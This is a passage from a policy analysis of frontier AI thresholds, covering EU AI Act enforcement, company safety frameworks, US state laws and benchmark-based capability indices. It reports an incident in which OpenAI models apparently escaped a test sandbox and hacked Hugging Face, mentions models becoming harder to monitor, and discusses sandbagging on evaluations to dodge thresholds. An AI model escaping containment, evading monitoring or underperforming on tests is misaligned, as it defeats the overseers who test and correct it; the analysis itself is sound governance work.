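The test for entering the class is therefore broader than the dangers the duties are meant to prevent. A model can enter because it does many things well, but its developer must then examine whether it could help someone make a pathogen. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) propose a "dual-trigger" framework that would combine a capability threshold with benchmarks for particular dangers. The most rigorous and costly safety tests would apply only to models that reach the capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. They acknowledge that safety benchmarks are still in development, so for now a regulator would know more about how capable a model is than about how dangerous it is.

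### What the Commission can demand

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. It used that year to help companies comply, especially those that followed the Code, according to EUbusiness. The Commission called its technical talks with developers a "first tool of choice" and said the talks would continue, and probably intensify, once enforcement began.

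If talks are not enough, the Commission can demand the documents a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. It can also do so at the request of the scientific panel, whose members would otherwise have little information for deciding whether a model warrants an alert.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can then test the model if the documents do not settle whether a developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which brings together the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

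Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, the Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging. This protects the tests, because a developer who could read the logs would see the questions and might train its next model on them.

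When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the past 12 months. The developer can object that an expert is not independent but cannot veto the appointment. These powers would make outside testers much less dependent on a developer's goodwill.

The Commission can require a developer to reduce risks and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to a breach, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

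### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office already had a working view of which developers were in that class. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not name them to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She confirmed only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, and said that others had got no questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

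Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, how they use outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

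These requests came after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a *New York Times* report that found it was unclear whether the Act covered the case, because it generally exempts testing before release. A rule for models on the market is poorly suited to a danger that can arise during testing. The notification duty applies before training ends, but being notified of a model does not give regulators clear authority over how the company tests it.

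On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers this the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

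Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two other members of the Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, including how much compute they used and how their models scored. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims.

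Staffing limits how much the AI Office can check. The Associated Press article *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes an enforcement team of 38, and the *New York Times* counted about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, but it first met only shortly before enforcement began, a year after the duties took effect.

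### Why the line still rests on compute

In practice, the EU's capability definition still depends heavily on the compute threshold, because Article 51 sets a number only for operations. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal Commission document had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its list of priorities for the year. A company whose model fell just below 10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore had to judge, without an official test or required score, whether the model matched the most advanced ones.

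Maldonado argues that compute thresholds in general have no strong technical basis. One of her reasons is that developers can derive a capable model from a larger one with a fraction of the original compute. In distillation, for example, a small model learns to imitate a large one's output. The EU's broad counting method captures part of this because it includes the operations used to generate synthetic data, but those may be far fewer than the operations used to train the large model.

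Defenders of the Act can reply that the Commission does not need a new law to update the thresholds. Article 51 directs it to amend them by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons, and lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators. Maldonado cites this power and the relative definition as existing legal examples of a frontier definition that can change with the technology. Because the power is explicit, it also avoids the problem that *Loper Bright* created for US agencies relying on vague statutes.

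However, the Act does not make clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. To keep covering the same level of ability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. At the estimated sixfold gain a year, an ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in August 2024 would take about 2.8×10<sup>23</sup> two years later. But Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced models, and a developer using the same methods as the leaders needs roughly as much compute as they do to match them. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler gave in 2024, a threshold kept at the same fraction of their compute would rise to 1.6×10<sup>26</sup> over the same two years, more than 500 times the lower figure.

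Neither number is satisfactory. The lower one would cover many models far from the frontier, which the Act's definition excludes, and the higher one would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. Leaving the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> partly avoids both mistakes, but the Commission must then deal with a growing group of models that are above the threshold and well behind the leaders. Changing the number cannot fix this by itself, because the threshold measures training compute and the definition is based on capabilities. The Commission would also have to use its power to add benchmarks.

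The European Commission has commissioned research that could help. In October 2025 it published six outside studies for its Joint Research Centre, which gives it scientific advice. They cover compute thresholds, ways to tell when a modified model counts as a new one, safety benchmarks and the number of people who use a model. One proposes a formula for combining many benchmark scores into a single capability number.

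### Counting users instead of abilities

In the study on users, a team led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy argues that a model can pose a systemic risk even if it is far from the frontier. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises the proposal. The team defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, for example through a chatbot or an image generator. If millions of people use a biased or misleading model every day, small effects on each of them could together change what the public believes.

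Companies would report their user numbers, which most already track, to the AI Office every month. Those with a few thousand users would be exempt, while a model that reached millions of people could face more oversight. The study outlines several possible thresholds.

The Act already leaves room for the proposed regular count of people. Recital 111 mentions significant impact on the market through reach as well as high-impact capabilities, and Annex XIII lists both business users and registered end-users. Counting people would track the harm that Röttger and Hovy describe more closely than counting business accounts, because a single business account can belong to a shop with two employees or to a service with 20 million customers.

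Reach is also easier to understand than a benchmark score, and a company has little reason to make its product less popular to stay below a threshold. It could still underreport its users, so the AI Office would need a way to check. Counting would be hardest for models with published weights, because people can run their own copies outside the developer's services.

The study acknowledges that including reach would bring more companies under the rules and that regulators would need expertise in social effects such as bias and misinformation. How far oversight should extend beyond frontier models is partly a political decision. The Act also creates a legal difficulty because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. A company with a popular but mediocre chatbot could argue that its model lacks such capabilities and therefore cannot pose a systemic risk. The Commission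 could reply that Article 51 allows it to designate a model for equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and that the words "or an impact" would be redundant if high capability were always necessary.

Even if the Commission won that argument, some of the existing duties would suit such a model better than others. Tests of a mediocre chatbot would probably reveal little about biological weapons risk but could reveal a lot about whether it manipulates its users. A threshold based on user numbers also could not trigger precautions during training, but it could prompt the AI Office to look at a model that had become important without coming close to a record.

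## 2023 to 2026: company thresholds and the US state laws built on them

California, New York and Illinois, the three US states that regulate frontier models, leave much more to the companies than the EU does. Training compute determines which models their laws cover. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous ability and chooses the safeguards that apply above them. Some developers had been doing this voluntarily since 2023, and the states made it a legal duty.

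### How companies came to write their own thresholds

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that developers decide in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic piloted the first such policy that September. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published policies by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 companies had not published one.

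Nine of the 12 policies contain capability thresholds, the exceptions being those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Eight policies state when the company would stop developing a model. Only seven commit the company to elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show its full ability in a test. Without elicitation, a model that could exceed a threshold may score below it.

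Elon Musk's company xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores for their thresholds, while most of the other companies describe dangerous abilities in words. Microsoft argues in its policy that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while frontier risks are still being understood. That flexibility also makes it harder for an outsider to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

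### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone who has basic technical training and wants to make a known weapon but lacks the expertise. Such assistance is help beyond what that person could get from the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI then needs a test for that ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one suitable design, in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps, some with access to the model and some without. Testers compare how often each group succeeds.

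OpenAI's policy forbids releasing a model that crosses the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company must also keep the model suitably secure during development. If a model crosses the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse and accidents during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

In an invented trial, 20 novices work without the model and 20 with it. Three people in the first group finish the simulated task and nine in the second, so the success rate rises from 15% to 45%. The 95% margin of error on that 30-point gain is

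*1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.27*

The true gain could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 57 points. A trial with 160 people would halve the margin of error, but OpenAI's staff would still have to decide how large a gain is "meaningful", because the company's definition gives no figure. Under Anterola and colleagues' method, a limit on yearly harm would instead determine how much a model may raise an attacker's chance of success.

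Trials with people are slow, so developers also use evidence that is quicker to gather. Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet with trials on novices, tests of whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and a public biology benchmark. Test results often fall close to the threshold. OpenAI judged that its deep research system, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A company in that position can add safeguards early and make its product somewhat worse, or wait for clearer results and risk releasing a model that has already crossed the threshold.

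### Two companies, one danger

Anthropic has a similar threshold, called CBRN-3 after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table compares it with OpenAI's High threshold, using the versions METR reviewed in December 2025.

| | Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | OpenAI, policy version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
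| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known biological and chemical threats |
| What they can do with it | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a weapon |
| Comparison | None given in the definition | Tools available in 2021 |
| Next threshold up | Substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the engineering with no human involved |

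A model that helped novices make a known pathogen but not spread it would cross OpenAI's threshold, while Anthropic could argue that it had not crossed CBRN-3. A model useful only for radiological weapons would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. At the next level up, a model that could do all the laboratory engineering by itself would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold even if it offered little to a state programme that already employed experts.

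The fixed comparison with 2021 matters more as models improve. Suppose each year's model raises a novice's chance of success by four percentage points over the year before. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, it might never find a meaningful increase, but a comparison with 2021 would show a 20-point increase after five years. Meta's policy instead defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, this could keep a Meta model below the threshold because a rival's product already offered the same help.

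Companies can use the same label for different levels of capability. Microsoft rates a model "critical" if it makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI would rate a similar ability High and reserve Critical for new threats or fully automated work. A regulator who knows only that two models are "below critical" therefore cannot conclude that they are equally safe.

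All 12 companies expect to update their policies. The EU's Code of Practice partly limits what they can write. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities, make those levels measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached, so that there is always a next threshold to watch for. The US states adopted company thresholds without these conditions.

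### Three laws with one template

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper expected it to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The legislature describes published safety frameworks as an existing industry practice in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It made them mandatory because some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

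New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version in March 2026. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

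| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Large developer | Frontier developer with revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
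| Yearly outside audit | None | None | Large developers, from 2028 |

California and New York define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the report and state how far they involved outside evaluators. They must publish a safety framework and review it every year.

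A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

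Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. In both states the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both states also require large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, normally every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but New York has to approve it.

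The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement identifying their main owners and contact people. They must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services publishes the names of the companies that have filed, so the public can see which developers accept that the law covers them.

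The earlier version of New York's law was stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the penalties in that version were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That version defined a large developer by its total spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million according to JD Supra. It also covered some models made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended text has no such clause.

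CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest proposals failed and those closest to industry practice became law. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of its successors in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that duty. Lawmakers in California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluation but removed it from the final text. Illinois kept a version of it, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, with no equivalent in California or New York.

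### Holding companies to their own words

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains a test score or other measure of dangerous ability. SB 53, the California law, requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could all satisfy this requirement, although the same model might cross one company's threshold and not another's.

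Breaking such a promise is now illegal, whereas before 2026 a company would mainly have risked embarrassment. A large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, missing a report, or making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. For example, California's attorney general can sue a company that releases a model above a certain threshold without the safeguard its framework requires.

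Both laws, however, allow a large developer to make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law requires a regulator to approve the justification. A company could therefore raise a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one. The main restraint is that critics would be able to see the change.

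The penalties also give companies a reason to word their commitments vaguely. An attorney general can more easily prove a breach if a developer has promised to add safeguards once its model raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points than if it has promised to act when the model gives "significant" help. The penalties may be too small for this to matter much. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face it, while the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, but only large ones face civil penalties for breaches.

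Illinois's audit checks whether a company complies with its own framework, which should make it harder to hide a broken commitment, such as skipping a required test. But if the framework sets the threshold too high, the company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

The case for this approach is that legislators would probably have chosen worse thresholds. In 2023, harmless models made by hobbyists scored above the level at which the Center for AI Policy had proposed requiring a federal licence. Developers know their models better than any state agency does, and published frameworks let outsiders compare the companies' choices. If one set of thresholds proves sound, a later law could require all developers to use it.

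### Frontier models that are not "frontier models"

The state laws apply these duties only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that, in many cases considerably less, so the duties don't apply to them, even though some advanced the frontier.

These models stay below the threshold even under the state laws, which count compute used after pretraining. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company's figures already include training after pretraining. A reply points out that "most" means that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>.

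That possibility matters because the laws define the developer separately from the model. Suppose a large company trains one model with 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations and then, with better methods, a more capable one with 6×10<sup>25</sup>. It remains a frontier developer because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, however long ago. But the second model is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The company therefore does not have to cover it in its framework, publish a transparency report when releasing it, or report incidents involving it, although California encourages companies to report such incidents voluntarily. If the company had trained only the second model, it would not be a frontier developer.

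California's whistleblower protections cover more models. They apply to safety staff at frontier developers, but their definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from any foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model of any size. An employee who warned the attorney general that the smaller model posed a specific and substantial danger could therefore be protected, even though the company had no duty to publish anything about it.

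Outsiders may not be able to tell which models the law covers. AI companies generally keep their training compute secret, and they don't have to include it in the transparency report. If a company concludes that a model is below the threshold, it can publish nothing, which leaves the state without a calculation to check. This could repeat the "null compliance" that followed New York's earlier AI policy, although such companies may still release safety documents voluntarily, as many did before the laws existed.

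Anthropic supported SB 53 and described 10<sup>26</sup> as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. Companies rarely argue for rules that would burden them more than their rivals, so the proposal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic considers the current threshold too high.

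McCandlish also argued that July's attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. A lower threshold might not have changed that. California law counts an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. A break-in that hurts nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage could meet none of these conditions, whatever the model's training compute.

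The threshold also does not cover most distillation. It counts compute used to modify an earlier model, but training a new, smaller model on a larger one's output is not clearly a modification. The EU's broader count would cover part of this. Under the state definitions, a company could use 3×10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a large model, then use that model's output to train a small one with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and only the large model would clearly be covered.

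### Regulating the developer instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would avoid these questions by regulating the company itself. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the sum is only an illustration. Regulators could examine all of a covered company's frontier AI work.

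They argue that training compute will become harder to define as methods change. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the repeated work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, all its everyday use might count as training. It is also unclear how to treat a small model built on a design found using a larger, covered model. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another, and companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

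A model's size can also be a poor guide to the danger from a company's work. Hundreds of small models working together may pose as much risk as one large one. A company could let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, without there being a flaw in any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous because of something their maker does after they leave the factory. The United States accordingly regulates many banks as institutions and approves drugs one by one.

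They also reject using dangerous abilities as the condition for coverage. If a company came under heavy regulation only after finding such an ability, it would have a reason not to look for one. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because compute triggers its duties, whatever the tests show. But a company whose own framework requires expensive safeguards once a model crosses a threshold still benefits from weak testing.

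The table applies SB 53's threshold, Anthropic's proposal and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law to four invented models. The first three come from a company that earns billions and spends $8 billion a year on AI research, and the fourth from a start-up that spends $60 million.

| Invented model | SB 53 | 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers | $1 billion in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company, 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
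| Rich company, 6×10<sup>25</sup> operations | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Rich company, 8×10<sup>24</sup> operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up, 3×10<sup>24</sup> operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case for regulating developers, because a company at the frontier would stay covered however efficiently it trained. The start-up remains a problem because small companies would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan count this exemption as an advantage, since it protects competition and saves regulators' time, but it is less attractive if a small company can come close to the frontier cheaply, as DeepSeek did in mathematics with R1. DeepSeek had first paid for a large base model, but another company could have avoided that cost by starting from published weights.

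Under a spending threshold, companies would also argue over which salaries, chips and experiments count as advanced AI research, and some might move work into separate firms. Accountants and courts have long experience with such questions, which is one reason to expect them to handle these better than questions about what counts as a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest using a model's properties to determine whether a company is covered, but then extending the duties to all the company's risky activities. SB 53 partly does this by requiring companies' frameworks to address internal governance and the theft of unreleased models, but only in connection with models above the threshold.

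The Institute for Law & AI's main argument for compute thresholds, that a company can work out before training whether a rule will cover it, still applies. But defenders of compute thresholds wanted other measures to supplement them, and the state laws cover only companies above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The laws add a revenue test, but it only determines which of those companies have the heaviest duties.

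Neither California nor New York expressly lets an agency change the compute threshold. California's SB 1047 would have allowed that from 2027, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, with more due every year after that. New York's office must include any recommended updates in a yearly report from 2028. It can also write rules to implement the law and consider extra reporting requirements.

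California's instructions for the review favour compute or spending over test scores. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test does badly on the first criterion because nobody can test a model before it is trained. The department must also align its definition with any in federal law, as far as this suits the purposes of SB 53. But it must also aim for a definition that covers models at the frontier of AI development, and Anthropic's figures show that 10<sup>26</sup> operations no longer does.

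## 2025: combining many benchmark scores into one capability number

Anthropic's most efficient models fall outside California's law because the state counts training operations instead of measuring ability. A regulator that wanted to measure ability directly would need more than one benchmark. Each covers only a few skills, and within a few years most reach saturation, the point at which the top models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. Developers also pick different benchmarks for different models, so competing models may have few scores in common.

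In 2025 researchers published two methods for combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, called a capability index. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes an index, designed for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, to quantify the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models. The research group Epoch AI built the other, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to track AI progress over periods longer than any single benchmark remains useful.

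### A weighted average for the EU

Hobbhahn and colleagues start with a basket of benchmarks that test general abilities. Each should be widely accepted, public and cheap to run, which they put at no more than about $1,000 and three days' work for one person. A benchmark leaves the basket once the three best models come within one percentage point of its maximum. Their suggested basket has six:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam on which the Center for AI Policy wanted to base its licences
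- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks
- small subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which test whether a model can work as a software or machine-learning engineer

For a trial run they used the first four benchmarks and 33 models. To decide how much each benchmark should count, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. It works best if the benchmarks have a common scale, so they first subtracted each benchmark's average and divided by its spread. A model's combined score is then

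*Score = Σ p<sub>i</sub> × (x<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>) ÷ s<sub>i</sub>*

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the model's result on benchmark *i*, *m<sub>i</sub>* the average result of all the models, *s<sub>i</sub>* the spread of their results, and *p<sub>i</sub>* the weight that the analysis finds. With the numbers from the trial, this becomes

*Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25*

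with each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because the models' results on it were closest together, so one extra point there means more. After adjusting for spread, the four benchmarks count almost equally, at 23% to 26% each.

The regulator sets the capability threshold by choosing a reference model that it considers just capable enough to be covered. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as an example.

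| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH, level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | 63.8% |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | 63.5% |

For GPT-4o, the sum is 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98 (0.99 with unrounded weights). OpenAI's o3-mini is far above the threshold. Mistral Large misses it by 0.05, a gap that about three more correct answers on the 198-question GPQA-diamond would have closed. A plain average puts the three models in the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version with nearly equal weights, which would be easier to explain to a court, and they expect it to lose very little accuracy.

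Nine of the 33 models score at or above GPT-4o, including DeepSeek-V3, which falls below the EU's compute threshold. The formula can therefore catch efficient models that the compute threshold misses. If the regulator had chosen OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference, only two models would have qualified. The choice of reference model matters far more than the exact weights, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave it to the regulator as a question of law, policy and risk. They suggest that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic references by July 2025.

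### Renewing the line and catching deliberate failure

Every six months, the regulator would replace saturated benchmarks, update the instructions for running the tests and reset the threshold. The new threshold should separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect some older models to fall below the threshold as it rises. They therefore assume that a model can lose its high-impact capabilities simply because newer models surpass it, but the Act leaves that unclear.

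A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could train its model to do badly or test it carelessly. The proposal forbids training on the test questions, whether to raise a score or lower it, and relies on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect violations. It also sets rules for running each test, such as requiring the model to reason step by step without seeing worked examples and, for most tests, having the company average three runs. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the same methods, its figure replaces the company's. Companies also have a commercial reason not to lower their scores, since customers look at the same scores.

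To avoid running expensive tests on weak models, Hobbhahn and colleagues would stop testing any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. Models that pass must then score at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH before they take the remaining tests. These percentages are only illustrative, but any such filter makes cheating easier by weakening the protection that comes from combining tests. Under the formula alone, o3-mini would stay above GPT-4o's line even if it scored zero on MMLU-Pro. With the filter, its developer could get the model below that line by lowering its MMLU-Pro score from 79% to 64%. Occasional checks on the other benchmarks would make this riskier.

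A capable model can also fail by accident. In the trial run, DeepSeek's R1, which had matched o1 at competition mathematics, came third from last because it kept using up its token allowance before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues left the result in and described the trial as a proof of concept. A regulator that accepted such a result would have exempted one of the best models of early 2025.

They also checked how much the ranking depended on any one benchmark. The rank correlations they report imply that dropping one of the four reverses the order of about 18 to 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models. They consider this robust enough for practical purposes, but a single reversal could determine whether extra duties apply to a model as close to the line as Mistral Large.

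Companies need to see benchmark questions to assess their own models, but public questions can end up in training data. The proposal therefore allows the regulator to keep hidden tests. If the regulator used only hidden tests, however, companies could no longer tell by themselves whether the rules covered them.

A weighted average also requires results for every model on the same benchmarks, or estimates of the missing results. When the regulator replaces a benchmark, the scale changes, so a score of 0.99 in one half-year cannot be compared with 0.99 in the next.

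### Comparing models that took different tests

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with both problems. Suppose Ana gets 60% on an easy exam and Ben gets 60% on a hard one. Ben is probably the better student, but an examiner can't tell by how much without knowing how much harder his exam was. The examiner can estimate this if enough other students took both exams.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat AI models as the students and benchmarks as the exams. Their equation is

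*Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)*

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* the benchmark's slope. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A better model scores higher, first quickly and then more slowly as it approaches 100%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around the halfway point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21.

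| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates these models better but is useful over a narrower range. A model must gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

Once the difficulty and slope are known, the equation also works in reverse:

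*C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α*

Suppose one model was tested only on WeirdML and scored 59%. Its capability is 145.4 + 0.36 ÷ 0.08, or about 150. Another was tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%, which gives 145.4 + 0.94 ÷ 0.21, also about 150. The two models appear equally capable even though they have no test in common.

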